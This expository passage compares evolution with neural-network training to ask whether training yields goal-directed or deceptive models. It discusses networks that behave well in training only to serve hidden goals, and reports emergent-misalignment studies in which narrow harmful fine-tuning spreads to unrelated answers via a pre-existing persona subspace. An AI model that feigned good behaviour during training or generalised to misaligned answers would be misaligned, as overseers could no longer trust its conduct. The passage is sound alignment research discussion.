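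Some internal structure recurs when models are trained with different seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found striking similarity in the large-scale organization of four such small models, though one feature developed differently. But *Position* (2026) points out that researchers who identify a circuit in one model usually can't say whether it would appear with another seed or in a model of another size.

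### How alignment researchers use the contrast

Alignment researchers want to know whether training will produce networks that pursue goals of their own. They worry especially about deceptive networks, which would behave well in training only because doing so served some other goal.

Some researchers treat evolution as a warning about training neural networks. Evolution selected for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things, and training might likewise produce a network whose goals differ from the training objective. Selection theorems support part of this reasoning, because they are meant to apply to any process that selects strongly for performance. If gradient descent also gets past obstacles more easily than evolution does, it might build goal-directed structure more readily.

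Others reply that evolution is a poor precedent. Selection changes genes, which set up a brain that then learns for itself, whereas gradient descent adjusts a network's computations directly, example by example. One might therefore expect training to shape the network's motives more closely and to remove parts that don't serve the objective. Some researchers also doubt that strong optimization has to produce agents.

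The experiments count against the strongest version of each view. Lubana and colleagues' networks kept relying on boxes that no longer helped, so gradient descent does not reliably remove features that don't lower the loss. It also does not reliably reach the structure developers want, even when a low-loss path leads there. A deceptive network and an honest one could have the same training loss. Which one training produced would then depend on the starting weights, the order of learning and the network's bias towards simple functions.

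Emergent misalignment shows how much a model's existing structure can matter. A language model fine-tuned on harmful examples in one narrow field can start to behave badly in unrelated ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced this to a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made 27.7 per cent of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

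This is good evidence that fine-tuning used a structure the model already had, much as evolution reuses existing parts. It is weaker evidence that training could not have built a substitute, since the objective rewarded only the narrow behaviour. Two other studies suggest the outcome is fairly consistent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their contribution to misalignment and found that three of the top five locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule in search of other solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. None of this research shows that the models plan or deceive.

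### Could training build an internal planner?

Suppose a planner has three parts: one predicts the results of possible actions, another rates those results, and a third chooses the action with the best rating. In a game with only ten positions, a list of ten good moves would work just as well. The planner has an advantage when there are too many situations for a network to store a response to each.

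If each of three parts is useless without the others, a population that gains one whole part at a time has to pass through two intermediate stages with no benefit. These stages form a plateau if the parts have no effect on fitness by themselves, and a wide valley if they reduce it. Gradient descent can strengthen weak versions of all three parts together, as it did in about 100 time units in the earlier example of three weights. But a penalty on the weights, or a reward given only for complete success, could prevent this.

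Some of the parts needed for planning may well be useful on their own. A language model that can predict the results of actions will predict text better, and an animal that can rate its situation can learn which habits to repeat. Evolution and training could therefore develop some of these parts before there was any planning.

Simpler solutions can also delay planning or prevent it from being learned. Suppose the network first learns habits that are enough for nine examples in ten. Only the remaining tenth then provides a slope towards planning, so the plateau lasts about 1,000 time units instead of 100. If habits are enough for every example, the slope disappears once the network has learned them, even if a low-loss path leads from there to a network that plans. Adding examples on which the habits fail would restore the slope.
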